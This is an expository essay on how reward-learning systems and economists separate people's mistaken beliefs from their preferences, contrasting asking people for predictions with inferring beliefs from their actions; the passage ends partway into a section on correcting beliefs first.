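# Asking people to predict outcomes as a way to measure what they believe about how the world works

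## Why choices alone do not separate false beliefs from preferences

Reward learning is a group of machine-learning methods for inferring what a person wants from their behaviour, so that a robot or program can pursue goals that nobody has managed to write down correctly by hand. The behaviour can be a demonstration of a task, a correction to a robot's plan, a rating, or a choice between two recordings of a robot at work. Records of such behaviour are called preference data. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a well-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which engineers first fit a numerical score to preference data and then train a system to maximise that score.

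People choose according to both what they want and what they expect to happen, and preference data mix the two. In *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, Gong and Zhang (2020) describe a robot vacuum cleaner that cannot grip hardwood and may get stuck on it. The robot cleans most of the house but stays out of the living room, which has a hardwood floor. An owner who knew about the grip problem would rate this highly, but one who doesn't know gives it a low rating. A system that learns from that rating may conclude that the owner dislikes what was in fact good work. One remedy is to ask the owner separately what would happen if the robot drove into the living room. Whether this question is needed depends on how much the system can learn from ratings and choices alone.

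### States, actions and what people believe about them

Researchers usually describe these problems as Markov decision processes. Each has a set of states, such as the squares of a grid on which a robot can stand, and a set of actions, such as moving up or left. The dynamics give the probability of each next state after an action in a given state. The reward function gives a number for how much a person values each state or outcome. A policy gives an action for every state.

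Dynamics and reward together determine each action's expected value, which is the total reward that follows it, averaged over all possible futures according to their probability. People do not always take the action with the highest expected value, so most methods assume that they are noisily rational. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses the common form of this assumption, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(α × expected value). At α = 0 the person chooses at random. As α grows, the person picks the best action more reliably, and mistakes that lose a lot of expected value become rarer than mistakes that lose little.

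The rule does not specify whose probabilities go into the expected value. They have to be the person's own, since nobody can plan with probabilities they don't know. A person's internal dynamics model is what they believe the dynamics to be, and it may be wrong. Many reward-learning methods use the true dynamics instead, often as an unstated assumption.

In answering a prediction question, people say what they think will happen next, or what an action will cause, rather than what they want. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, for instance, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) had people rate how likely a character was to slip on a planned route. The answer is a stated belief, whereas a belief that a researcher estimates from actions or feedback is an inferred belief.

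### A detour around a cliff

Suppose a robot makes regular trips across a field, and the short way runs along the edge of a cliff. Before each trip, a person decides whether to send it along the edge or on a detour. Only the length of the detour changes from trip to trip. The person orders the detour whenever it adds fewer than 12 steps, and otherwise lets the robot take the edge.

Let p be the person's estimate of the chance of falling along the edge, and let L be the loss from a fall, measured in steps. The person's expected loss is p × L on the edge and d, the number of extra steps, on the detour. The detour is the better choice when d is smaller than p × L. The person switches at d = 12, so p × L = 12, but we can't work out p or L separately from the choices.

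Now suppose the true chance of a fall is 0.01. A system that assumes the person knows this will calculate the loss from a fall as 12 / 0.01 = 1,200 steps. If the person believes the chance is 0.2, the loss is 12 / 0.2 = 60 steps. The two explanations differ by a factor of twenty in how bad a fall is for the person, but they predict the same choice on every trip.

| Believed chance of a fall (p) | Loss that fits the choices (L) | Detour at which this person would switch if told the true chance, 0.01 |
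|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,200 steps | 12 steps |
| 0.05 | 240 steps | 2.4 steps |
| 0.2 | 60 steps | 0.6 steps |
| 1 | 12 steps | 0.12 steps |

The right-hand column shows why the difference matters in practice. A person with a loss of 60 who learned the true odds would stop ordering detours, because avoiding the risk is not worth even one extra step, but a robot that has learned a loss of 1,200 will go on making them. On another ledge, where the true chance of a fall is 0.1, the robot will accept detours of up to 120 steps, although the person's real loss justifies only 6. Its predictions of the person's choices at the original cliff are perfect, so no test on that data will expose the error.

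It is tempting to think that a larger record would settle the matter. Under the noisily rational rule, the probability that the person orders a detour of length d is

1 / (1 + exp(−α(p × L − d))).

With α at 0.5, this person orders a 10-step detour about 73% of the time, a 12-step detour half the time and a 14-step detour about 27% of the time. The belief and the loss enter the formula only as a product, so any two pairs of belief and loss with the same product give the same probability to every possible record of the person's choices, however long.

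The midpoint of the curve gives the product pL and its steepness gives α, and more choices make both estimates more precise. If the detours on offer are all close to 12 steps, the standard error of the product is about 0.4 steps after a hundred choices and about 0.04 after ten thousand. Even then, L could be 12, 60 or a million. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data would leave only one possible value for it. These choices identify the product but not p or L separately. A Bayesian who starts out thinking that (0.01, 1,200) is three times as plausible as (0.2, 60) will still think so after seeing all the choices. Any estimate of L therefore depends on an assumption about p.

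Observing choices at more cliffs doesn't separate beliefs from preferences either. If the same person switches at 30 steps beside a second cliff, they must believe the chance of losing the robot is two and a half times as high there as at the first. But each new cliff adds another unknown belief, so ten cliffs give ten products and eleven unknowns, which are the ten beliefs and the size of the loss. To separate them using choices alone, we need a choice in which the odds are not in doubt. For example, if the person must either take a 100-step detour or lose the robot for certain, someone who considers the loss as bad as 1,200 extra steps takes the detour, while someone who considers it as bad as 60 gives up the robot. People never face that choice on ordinary trips past a cliff.

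### Other false beliefs, and how much damage they do

A false belief can be about something other than a number, such as where a move leads. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) imagine a robot looking for treasure on a grid, and a person who wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right. That person will prefer a move to the left because they think it brings the robot closer to the treasure. Under one existing model of choice, a system that uses the true map and assumes the person knows it too will infer that the left side of the grid is itself very valuable.

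Evans and his co-authors describe a case in which a person's belief determines whether a choice is evidence about a preference at all. Their character takes a roundabout walk to a vegetarian cafe in a neighbourhood where the noodle shop is closed. The walk is good evidence of a taste for noodles if the character was confident that the noodle shop was open, but no evidence about noodles either way if the character knew it was closed. Evans and colleagues conclude that when false beliefs are possible, a few observed actions will often fit more than one set of preferences.

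Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) works out mathematically how far a person may depart from three standard models of behaviour before the inferred reward function goes wrong. All three models treat people as optimal or nearly so. Their plain-language summary, *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), reports that none of the three is robust to wrong dynamics (a wrong model of how actions lead to outcomes), even with infinite data. A follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), adds that very mild errors in the behavioural model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

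Those results show what can happen, while *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports simulations in particular environments, with demonstrators who underestimated the chance that a move would go astray. When the false belief changed the demonstrator's policy only a little, the inferred reward was off only a little. Similarly, if somebody at the cliff believes the probability is 0.012 when it is 0.01, and their real loss is 1,000 steps, the estimate is 1,200. That is a fifth too high, which many applications could tolerate. At the other extreme, Gong and Zhang ran tests that included simulated raters who thought the robot's "up" command moved it down. They report that biased beliefs can make the learned preferences completely opposite to the true ones. The harm therefore depends on how wrong the person's beliefs are, which the choices at the cliff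 don't reveal.

### What Armstrong and Mindermann proved

In the cliff example, the learning system assumes that the person weighs costs sensibly, given their belief, and makes only random mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what the system could still infer without these assumptions.

A person can be modelled as a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's good sense, along with every bias, memory lapse and false belief. Suppose a system already has the person's entire policy and the true dynamics of the environment. This is the most that observation could provide, so watching the person for longer would add nothing.

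Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. A planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour fits every reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any preference. This problem differs from the better-known ambiguities of reward inference. Doubling every reward, for instance, is harmless because it changes no optimal choice. Some other ambiguities go away if one watches a person who chooses optimally in enough different environments, but ambiguity about a person's rationality may remain.

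The natural reply is that such planners are silly and that a sensible system would prefer simpler explanations. Most of the paper is a response to this. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation, and they exhibit three explanations that are about as short as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to act this way.
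- The person wants, at each moment, to perform exactly the act they perform.
- The person hates exactly the acts they perform, and always picks what they hate most.

Worse, reversing the sign of both parts of the true explanation gives another explanation that predicts the same behaviour, and its program is hardly any longer. The person it describes wants the opposite of what the real person wants and plans to get as little of it as possible. At the cliff, this person wants the robot to fall and reliably chooses the option that is worse by their own preferences. Simplicity gives no reason to prefer the ordinary explanation to this one.

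Two parts of the argument are less firmly established than the theorem. The results about simplicity hold for programming languages that are "reasonable" in a sense the paper defines. The claim that a sensible explanation is longer than the silly ones is a conjecture, supported by evidence that human judgements of rationality are intricate and variable. The paper concludes that a system needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, and that observation can't supply them.

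This does not mean that inferring preferences is hopeless, though people sometimes read it that way. Armstrong and Mindermann say that a few modest assumptions might be enough to make it possible to learn the rest from data, and *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tested algorithms that try to learn a demonstrator's biases together with the reward. In the cliff example, assuming noisy rationality already rules out a person who wants to fall, because p cannot be negative and so L must be positive. Only a single curve of pairs remains, those with p × L = 12. That ambiguity is much smaller than the one in the theorem, and the theorem does not show that it is impossible to remove.

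The theorem also does not cover evidence from outside the policy. In one of the paper's appendices, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob has been playing very confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and believe from the cards that she will win, or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and believe from his confidence that he will. These two reward functions are exact opposites, and which one fits her call depends on what she believes about Bob's hand. Examining her reasoning could settle the question. In practice, so could watching her play when she knows what Bob holds, though according to the paper, interpreting behaviour this way already relies on a great many normative assumptions.

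An answer to a prediction question is a sort of report on the reasoning behind a person's choices, but it is also behaviour, and a system that allowed for every conceivable planner could explain it away like any other behaviour. The answer helps only if we assume it comes from the same belief that drives the choices. This assumption is also normative, but it is far smaller than assuming that everybody's beliefs are true.

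Researchers have responded in three ways. The first is to ask for the belief. If the person at the cliff says 0.2, the loss is about 60, and a joint likelihood can weigh answers and choices together. The second is to infer the belief from actions, as Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) do in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* by first observing people at tasks whose rewards are already known. The third, proposed by Marklund and Van Roy, is to infer the reward function without knowing the belief. They model a choice between two stretches of behaviour with one term for the reward along the way and another for whatever the person expects afterwards. Under their axioms, this recovers the correct reward function even if the expectation is wrong.

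## The case for asking people directly

A person's choices at the cliff give a single number, 12 steps, which is the product of a believed risk and a loss. A second number would separate the two, and the obvious way to get one is to ask the person. Researchers who favour asking treat the answers as another kind of data, with its own errors, and fit one model to the answers and choices together.

### One model for choices and answers

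Let R be the reward function and T the person's internal dynamics model. The joint likelihood is the probability of everything the person chose and said, given some R and T:

P(choices, answers | R, T) = P(choices | R, T) × P(answers | T)

The first factor is a model of choice, such as the noisily rational rule, and depends on both R and T. The second describes how a person with beliefs T answers prediction questions, allowing for answer noise, which is variation in the answers that doesn't come from the beliefs. The argument depends on R not appearing in the second factor. If we have only choices, a larger loss can always make up for a smaller believed risk, but if we also have answers, any such trade makes those answers less probable.

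In the cliff example, R is the loss L, and T is p, the believed chance of a fall. Suppose we ask the person, "If the robot made 100 trips along the edge, on how many would it fall?" and the person says 20. If we take this answer at face value, p is 0.2, and since p × L = 12, L is 60 steps.

Real answers are less exact than this, so suppose they scatter around the belief with a standard deviation of 5 falls in 100. Beliefs from 0.1 to 0.3 are then within two standard deviations of the answer, and they correspond to losses from 120 down to 40 steps. This range is wide, but it excludes the loss of 1,200 that the true odds would imply. If the noise is normally distributed, an answer of 20 is well over a thousand times more probable under a belief of 0.2 than under a belief of 0.01. A Bayesian who initially thought the pair (0.01, 1,200) three times as plausible as (0.2, 60) would now favour (0.2,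 60) by about 450 to 1.

One answer can also help us work out beliefs we didn't ask about. Choices at ten cliffs give us ten products but leave eleven unknowns, the ten chances of a fall and L. The answer about the first cliff supplies the missing equation. If L is 60 and the person switches at 30 steps beside the second cliff, they must think the chance of a fall there is 0.5. We can then check the model by asking about the second cliff as well. An answer of "about 50" would fit the model, but "about 20" would mean that something in it is wrong.

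### What has to be true of the answers

The argument holds only if people's answers do not depend on what they want, the same belief underlies their answers and their choices, and the questions cover the transitions that matter to those choices.

Suppose the person believes the chance of a fall is 20 in 100 but says 40 in 100, because they dread a fall and hope somebody will put up a fence. The system divides 12 by 0.4 and gets a loss of 30. Dividing by 0.2 would have given 60, so the system's estimate of how much they mind a fall is half what it should be.

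A person's beliefs and wants can be related. An anxious person may overestimate the danger and also hate losing the robot, and the calculation still works for that person as long as they report their belief honestly. Problems arise when a researcher pools many people and assumes that differences in their beliefs are unrelated to differences in what they want.

Honest answers can mislead too, if they reflect a different belief from the one that guides the person's choices. The person might order detours because they picture the robot falling, but answer the question by counting the falls they remember. If they choose as though the risk were 0.2 but report 0.05, the estimated loss is 240 steps when it should be 60. How often this happens has to be measured by experiment.

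Coverage depends partly on which questions the researcher asks. An answer about the edge in dry weather doesn't show what the person expects in the rain, so if most of the detours were on wet days, the researcher has asked about the wrong transition.

### A few questions in place of a full table

Asking about every action in every state would be the simplest way to cover everything, but the list of questions grows quickly. Gong and Zhang ran their simulated tests on a grid of 49 squares with four movement commands. They modelled the rater's belief as 196 probability distributions, one for each pair of square and command, and estimated them from ratings. Even if a command can only move the robot to a neighbouring square or leave it where it is, these distributions contain more than 600 probabilities. Nobody would answer that many questions, and for a car or a robot arm, whose position varies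 continuously, the list would be infinite.

But people probably don't hold 600 unrelated beliefs about a grid. Some of Gong and Zhang's simulated raters had "up" and "down" swapped, and others had all four commands rotated, but each rater's mistake was the same in every square. Asking one question about each of the four commands would reveal either mistake.

More generally, a researcher can describe the internal dynamics model with a few parameters and ask only enough to estimate those:

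- **Slip chance.** If a command fails equally often in every square, one question about how many moves in 100 go astray fills in the whole table.
- **Friction.** A puck that starts at speed v slides a distance of v² / (2μg), where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Someone who expects a puck moving at 2 metres per second to stop after 1 metre is acting as if μ were about 0.2.
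- **Control delay.** Someone who expects a cursor moving at 10 centimetres per second to run on for 2 centimetres after they release the key believes in a delay of 0.2 seconds.

Estimating parameters from people's predictions requires assuming a formula for their beliefs, and that formula may not match what they believe even if it correctly describes the world. In the friction formula, doubling the speed makes the puck slide four times as far. Suppose the same person is asked about 4 metres per second and says 2 metres. They seem to think that distance grows in proportion to speed, and no value of μ fits both answers. It is therefore worth asking one or two more questions than are needed to estimate the parameters.

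### Manski's argument with his fellow economists

The most developed version of this case comes from economics. Economists traditionally infer what people want from what they choose, a method called revealed preference analysis. When outcomes are uncertain, they also need to know what people expect, and they have usually assumed rational expectations, meaning that people know the true probabilities. Researchers make much the same assumption when they use the true dynamics in a reward-learning system.

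Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argued that this practice had helped cause "a crisis of credibility" in the study of choice. He thought the assumption implausible because a teenager who wonders whether college will pay faces the same problem as labour economists, who disagree with one another. Neither can observe what college graduates would have earned without college. Manski also found that if young people ignore their own ability when they estimate the returns to schooling, a researcher who assumes that they consider it may wrongly conclude that they don't care about those returns.

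Manski's clearest example is the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters had taken as evidence that proposers value fairness. Manski considers six imaginary proposers, one for each combination of two kinds of preferences and three kinds of expectations.

Suppose a proposer offers another player a share of $10, and neither gets anything if the other player refuses. A purely selfish proposer who thinks the chance of acceptance equals the share on offer expects to earn (10 − c) × c/10 from an offer of c dollars, so he offers $5, which maximizes that amount. Another selfish proposer thinks an offer of nothing has a 50% chance of acceptance, rising steadily to certainty at $5, so he offers $2.50. A proposer with the same expectations who cares equally about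 both players' payoffs offers $5. Selfish and fair-minded people can therefore both offer exactly half.

Despite this problem, most economists refused to ask people what they expected. According to Manski, they thought one should believe what people do, not what they say, and for many years the profession more or less prohibited collecting subjective data. He looked for the evidence behind this attitude and found little. In 1946, the economist Fritz Machlup had criticised interviews that asked businessmen about their expected costs and revenues. Later studies, up to the early 1960s, found that households' verbal assessments of their future finances were little use for predicting what they bought.

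That second finding is evidence against vague verbal questions, but it has little bearing on numerical ones. In 1966 F. Thomas Juster asked consumers for the probability that they would buy a car or an appliance, and these probabilities predicted purchases better than yes-or-no statements of intention. Economists did not start collecting such data systematically for another 25 years.

When Manski began asking people for probabilities in the early 1990s, sceptics told him that people would refuse to answer or would say only 0, 50 or 100%. He reports that people answered as willingly as they answer ordinary attitude questions. They used the whole scale, mostly rounding to the nearest 5%, or to the nearest 1% near 0 and 100%.

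The answers also helped predict some outcomes. In a survey of older Americans, those who died within two years had on average given themselves a 45% chance of living to 75, while survivors had given themselves 65%. In another survey, people's expectations of being without health insurance came close to the rate a year later, but they greatly overestimated their risk of burglary. On average they put the chance of a break-in over the next year at 16 or 17%, while 3 to 5% reported one a year later.

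The burglary answers can still help an analyst learn what people want. If people believe burglars are that common and buy locks accordingly, the analyst needs the figure they believe, even though it is wrong. The answers would mislead the analyst if people said 16% but behaved as though the risk were 4%, and surveys of accuracy can't detect that. Manski concedes that people's ability to report probabilities does not prove that they use them to decide. Some may have only a vague range in mind, and he suggests letting them give one. In the cliff example, an answer of "10 to 30 falls in 100" would put the loss between 40 and 120 steps.

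Even the rounding he describes affects the loss. Someone who says 20 after rounding to the nearest 5 believes something between 17.5 and 22.5 in 100, which puts the loss between about 53 and 69 steps. Someone who says 1 after rounding to the nearest 1 believes something between 0.5 and 1.5 in 100, which puts the loss between 800 and 2,400 steps. Prediction questions are weakest for rare disasters, because the beliefs are small numbers and a small error in the answer changes the loss a great deal.

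Manski also worries that people answering a hypothetical question may assume a reason for the situation it describes. He discusses a survey that asked students what they would earn at 30 and 40 with only a high-school diploma, and what they would earn with a bachelor's degree. The questions deliberately gave no reason for either level of schooling, because a student who imagines *choosing* college may imagine circumstances in which college would be a good choice. He was not sure that the students understood the difference between having a degree and choosing to get one. The same problem could arise with the robot at the cliff if the weather varied. A person who would send the robot along the edge only on calm days might expect few falls on those trips, but many if it always went that way.

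He also acknowledges that knowing people's stated beliefs is not enough. A researcher still has to make untestable assumptions about how preferences vary across the population, and predicting what people will do after they learn something new requires knowing how their beliefs will change. A person with a loss of 60 will give up nearly all detours after hearing that the true risk is 0.01, but only if they believe it.

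### Stated beliefs inside models of choice

In 2004 Manski knew of only one published study that had used stated probabilities to analyse choices in this way. It was an experiment by Nyarko and Schotter (2002) in which players reported what they expected their opponents to do. Manski also mentioned unpublished work by Adeline Delavande, who had asked a small sample of sexually active young women in Chicago how likely they thought pregnancy, side effects and other outcomes were with each contraceptive method.

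Delavande (2008), in *Pill, Patch, or Shot?*, combined the answers with the methods the women actually used. She estimated a random utility model, in which the value of each option has a systematic part and a random part. In a simple version of such a model, the systematic part is

w₁ × P(pregnancy) + w₂ × P(infection) + w₃ × P(partner disapproves) + …

Because the stated beliefs supply the probabilities, researchers can use the choices to infer people's preferences, meaning how much weight they give each outcome. Effectiveness, protection against sexually transmitted diseases and a partner's disapproval mattered most. Delavande calls the expectations data "essential to identify preferences from beliefs".

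An earlier working paper, *Pill, Patch or Shot?*, reports that the women's expectations were on average consistent with actual outcomes in the population, but differed a great deal from one woman to the next. Assuming rational expectations can therefore mislead researchers even when the average belief is correct. For example, a woman might avoid the pill because she thinks it fails often. A researcher who assigns her the average belief has to explain her choice some other way, and might wrongly conclude that she cares little about effectiveness.

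Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population using Experimental Decisions*, ran Manski's ultimatum game with real players. They recruited from an internet panel representative of the Dutch population rather than using the usual students. Each of 377 proposers divided 10 euros by picking one of eight splits, none of them exactly even. Another 335 people played as responders and decided in advance which of the eight offers they would accept.

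After choosing an offer, about half of the proposers estimated how many people out of 100 would accept each possible offer, and the rest estimated how many would reject it. Nobody paid them for accuracy. Bellemare and colleagues put these questions last so that answering them could not influence the offers. But people who have just made an offer may overstate its chances of being accepted.

Bellemare and colleagues modeled proposers' stated beliefs together with their offers, rather than inserting the beliefs directly into the model of choice, for two reasons. First, proposers asked to estimate acceptances were more pessimistic than those asked to estimate rejections, though the wording couldn't have affected offers they had already made. Second, beliefs were correlated with preferences, as proposers who were optimistic about acceptance tended to mind less about ending up with less than the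 other player. The likelihood in their *Supplement* (2008) therefore multiplies the probability of a person's offer by the probability of their eight stated beliefs, as in the formula for the cliff. It then averages over unobserved differences between people, allowing optimism and preferences to be correlated.

For comparison, they fitted a second model that assumed proposers knew the true acceptance rates. Both models describe a person's dislike of unequal outcomes with one coefficient for being behind and another for being ahead. Both also include squared terms, so the dislike need not grow in proportion to the gap.

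| Average estimated coefficient | With stated beliefs | Assuming correct beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Proposers, dislike of being behind | 0.297 | 0.642 |
| Proposers, dislike of being ahead | 1.314 | 3.117 |
| Responders, dislike of being behind | 1.587 | 1.827 |
| Responders, dislike of being ahead | 1.742 | 1.901 |

Assuming correct beliefs more than doubled both coefficients for proposers. The responders' estimates changed much less, which makes sense because a responder knows the exact outcome of accepting or rejecting. The proposers' squared terms also changed, so the table does not show the whole difference between the models.

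The experiment had a way to check whether the change in the estimates was an improvement. Another 260 people played the dictator game, in which the other player has to take whatever the proposer gives. Since nobody can refuse, beliefs about refusal no longer matter, and the choice depends only on preferences. The trips past the cliff never offer a choice like this, where the odds are not in doubt.

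Bellemare and colleagues used the preferences estimated from the ultimatum game to predict how much these 260 dictators would give. The model with assumed beliefs predicted that 67% would give nothing and 2% would give 4.50 euros, but 7% gave nothing and 51% gave 4.50. The model with stated beliefs correctly predicted that 4.50 would be the most common amount, though it underestimated how many people would give 4.50 and overestimated how many would give 5.50. The test assumes that dictators have the same preferences as ultimatum proposers, which is reasonable because people were randomly assigned to the games.

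This is good evidence for asking, and better evidence than a closer fit to the original choices would have been. Asking also produced a finding that choices alone would not have shown. The model predicts that two groups of men without jobs, one young and well-educated and the other older and less educated, will both mostly make near-even offers in the ultimatum game. The younger men do it because they expect responders to reject less, and the older men because they dislike inequality.

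### Stated beliefs in economics since then

*Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models* (Koşar and O'Dea, 2022) surveys a literature that has grown a great deal since Manski complained of its absence. Economists have put stated beliefs into models of education, retirement, saving, job search and crime. They still study contraception this way too, as in Miller, de Paula and Valente's *Subjective expectations and demand for contraception* (2025). An earlier version of that study, from 2020, which Koşar and O'Dea discuss, traced part of the unmet need for contraception in sub-Saharan Africa to mistaken beliefs about the risk of pregnancy.

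Kapor and colleagues (2020) surveyed households in an American school district whose admissions system rewarded strategic applications, so parents could do better by considering their child's chances of admission. Many parents misjudged those chances. When the researchers included the parents' stated beliefs in their model, they found that switching to a system that gave no advantage to strategy would make families better off on the whole. A planner who assumed the parents were well informed would have wrongly concluded that the switch would do harm.

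Some evidence also comes from real changes in policy. De Bresser (2021) studied how people in the Netherlands changed their retirement plans after a pension reform, and found that a model with people's own survival expectations explained the response better than models with official life tables. But beliefs are not always so important. Delavande and colleagues (2020) found that differences in expectations explained some of the variation in how college students spent their time, but constraints such as a job or family responsibilities explained more.

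Manski thought the worry about answers of 0, 50 and 100% had largely been resolved, but in a newer survey Koşar and O'Dea describe an excess of these answers as a robust feature of the data. Someone who answers 50% may think the chance is even or may have no idea. Economists who use the data now often model the tendency to give these answers, which makes the second factor in the joint likelihood more realistic.

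Some economists think choices alone can sometimes reveal what people believe. An, Hu and Xiao (2018) studied dynamic models, in which a choice today affects the person's later situation. They report that in such models the probabilities of people's choices can identify both their preferences and their subjective expectations, even if those expectations are wrong. They applied the method to women's decisions about work. The trips at the cliff lack that structure because the length of today's detour doesn't affect tomorrow's.

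## The case for doing without the question

Some researchers would leave out prediction questions. They may think that people's actions are better evidence of their beliefs than their answers are, or that a system can learn what people want without knowing what they believe. The system could correct people's beliefs first, collect feedback only after they have seen the outcome, or use a model of choice that works even when beliefs are false.

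### The belief behind the action

The belief a person reports may not be the one that guides their choices. Reddy and colleagues suggest that even people who fully understand the real dynamics may plan with a simpler version, because planning with the full one takes too much mental effort. Someone who knows that ice is slippery might still brake as if the road were dry.

Researchers can also observe actions when they can't get answers. Reddy and colleagues hope that methods like theirs could reveal young children's intuitive physics without the need for verbal judgements. A reviewer of their paper points to Golub and colleagues (2013), who used a brain-computer interface to estimate the internal models of rhesus monkeys. Rafferty and colleagues have inferred students' misunderstandings from their moves in educational games.

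We could not separate the believed risk of a fall from the loss it causes by watching trips past the cliff, but we can work out both, without asking for either, if we add a task with known rewards. Suppose the person plays a game in which a fall loses them 100 points and each extra step loses them one. They order the detour whenever it adds fewer than 20 steps, so p × 100 = 20, where p is the believed probability of a fall, and p is 0.2. On ordinary trips they switch at 12 steps, so a fall is as bad to them as 12 / 0.2 = 60 extra steps.

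### Fitting beliefs to behaviour

Most tasks involve many moves in a row, and an early move can matter because of where it leads. Reddy and colleagues handle this with the soft Bellman equation. Let Q(s, a) be the value to the person of taking action a in state s. The person picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), which is the noisily rational rule again. The values satisfy

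Q(s, a) = average of [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] over next states s′ drawn from T,

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a′)), summed over all actions a′.

An action is worth its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The ordinary Bellman equation sets V(s) to the value of the best action, whereas the soft version makes V(s) higher when there are several good actions. If two actions are worth 2 each, V is log(2e²), or about 2.7, rather than 2.

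T is again the person's internal dynamics model. If they think that "left" moves the robot right, Q will be high for "left" whenever the target is on the right, and they will press it. The method works backwards from the pressing to the belief:

1. Record people's states and actions on several tasks with known rewards. The method doesn't use what actually happened next, because the actions depend on what the person expected to happen.
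2. Give each task its own estimate of Q, but use a single T for all of them.
3. Adjust the estimates to make the recorded actions probable, with a penalty whenever the two sides of the soft Bellman equation differ.

The quantity to minimise is

−Σ log P(action | state) + (ρ/2) × Σ (difference between the two sides)²,

where ρ sets the size of the penalty. Without it, Q could fit the actions on its own and reveal nothing about T.

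Even with known rewards, several versions of T often fit a person's actions equally well. If the person has only steered towards one target, a T in which every action leads straight to that target can explain what they did. Reddy and colleagues use two remedies, which they call regularisers. One is to collect demonstrations on several tasks with targets in different corners, because the same key press can't lead straight to all of them under a single T. The other is to assume that people only expect an action to do something that some action could really do. Under this assumption, a person might confuse "left" with "up", but couldn't believe that the robot jumps across the grid.

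One test used simulated people who had mixed up the commands on a grid of 49 squares, with 1,000 demonstrations for each task. More tasks gave more accurate estimates, and a mix-up that was the same in every square was much easier to learn than one that varied. Limiting beliefs to possible moves helped when the mix-up was the same everywhere, but had mixed effects when it varied. In another test, a simulated person ignored inertia, and the method correctly estimated that the person assumed zero inertia.

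Reddy and colleagues then tried to infer an unknown reward. A standard method failed under the assumption that the simulated people understood the commands, but recovered accurate rewards with the fitted beliefs. Estimating beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

The known rewards are important because, as Reddy and colleagues note, their algorithm can in principle work without them, but the correct internal dynamics are then usually too difficult to learn. Gong and Zhang's method tries to infer the rewards and the dynamics at once, from ratings. In a video game the designer sets the score, but one reviewer asked how anyone would get a person to pursue a prescribed reward in a real application.

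The estimate is wrong if people bring their own preferences to the task. Suppose the person hates seeing a robot fall, so a 100-point fall feels like 200 points to them. They will switch at 0.2 × 200 = 40 steps. The system divides by 100, gets p = 0.4, and calculates a real loss of 12 / 0.4 = 30 steps, half the true figure. A prediction question doesn't require people to accept a prescribed reward. An answer of "about 20 falls in 100 trips" would show that something was wrong with the 0.4.

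### Twelve people and a lunar lander

Reddy and colleagues also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. There were nine tasks, each with the flags in a different place. After some practice, each person played 45 rounds unaided and 45 with computer assistance. In the unaided rounds, people crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity.

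The researchers searched for a version of the game's physics in which this play would have made more sense. They tried 100 random settings of seven parameters, including engine power, and found that the speed of the game mattered most. The best-fitting version ran more slowly than the real game.

When a player pressed a key, the assistance program calculated where the lander would have gone in the slower version, then took whichever action would bring the real lander closest to that point. Players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often with this help (p < 0.0001 for both). On a seven-point scale, their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

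The fitted model was clearly useful, but the evidence that people believed it is weaker. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that the true internal dynamics of human players are unknown, so they had nothing to check the estimate against. The players may have known exactly how fast the lander falls but pressed the keys too late. A reviewer similarly asked whether time pressure alone could explain the mistakes in the paper's grid experiments. Making the lander respond more slowly should help a player with slow reactions as well as one with a false belief, and the assistance did reduce the lander's average speed by 30%. Fitting each player separately produced the same model, but this doesn't rule out slow reactions, which people can share as easily as a false belief.

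A prediction question could distinguish players who underestimate gravity from those who are merely slow. The researcher would pause the game and ask the player to mark where the lander will be in one second. Players who underestimate gravity will mark a point that is too high, while those who are merely slow will get it about right. This difference hardly matters for a program that helps people land, but it matters a lot for one that learns from their ratings of recorded landings, because being slow at the controls doesn't affect how a person rates a recording. The study didn't test that use, and its experiment on inferring rewards included only simulated people.

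Later work has dropped the assumption that beliefs stay fixed while the researcher collects data. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) use records of people learning a task, such as their first attempts to control an unfamiliar robot, to estimate a rule for how a person's internal model changes with each new observation. The general problem is too hard to compute, so they treat the physics as linear and the reward as quadratic, which gives a formula for what a person with any given belief would do. In a user study, a robot arm used such a rule to help people get better at operating it remotely.

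Tian and colleagues assume that the records contain no true data about people's internal models, "since this is not possible in practice". That is right if "true" means exact, but researchers could easily ask people to predict the arm's next movement before each attempt. The method explains changes in behaviour as changes in whichever part of the internal model the researcher has chosen to study. If someone starts moving the arm differently, they may have learned how heavy it is, or they may have changed their mind about where to put it. Their predictions would help researchers distinguish between these explanations.

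### Correcting the belief first

If false beliefs distort feedback, one could try to correct them before collecting it. Once the person at the cliff accepts the true odds and switches at 0.6 steps, a system that assumes the person's beliefs are true calculates the correct loss, 0.6 / 0.01 = 60.

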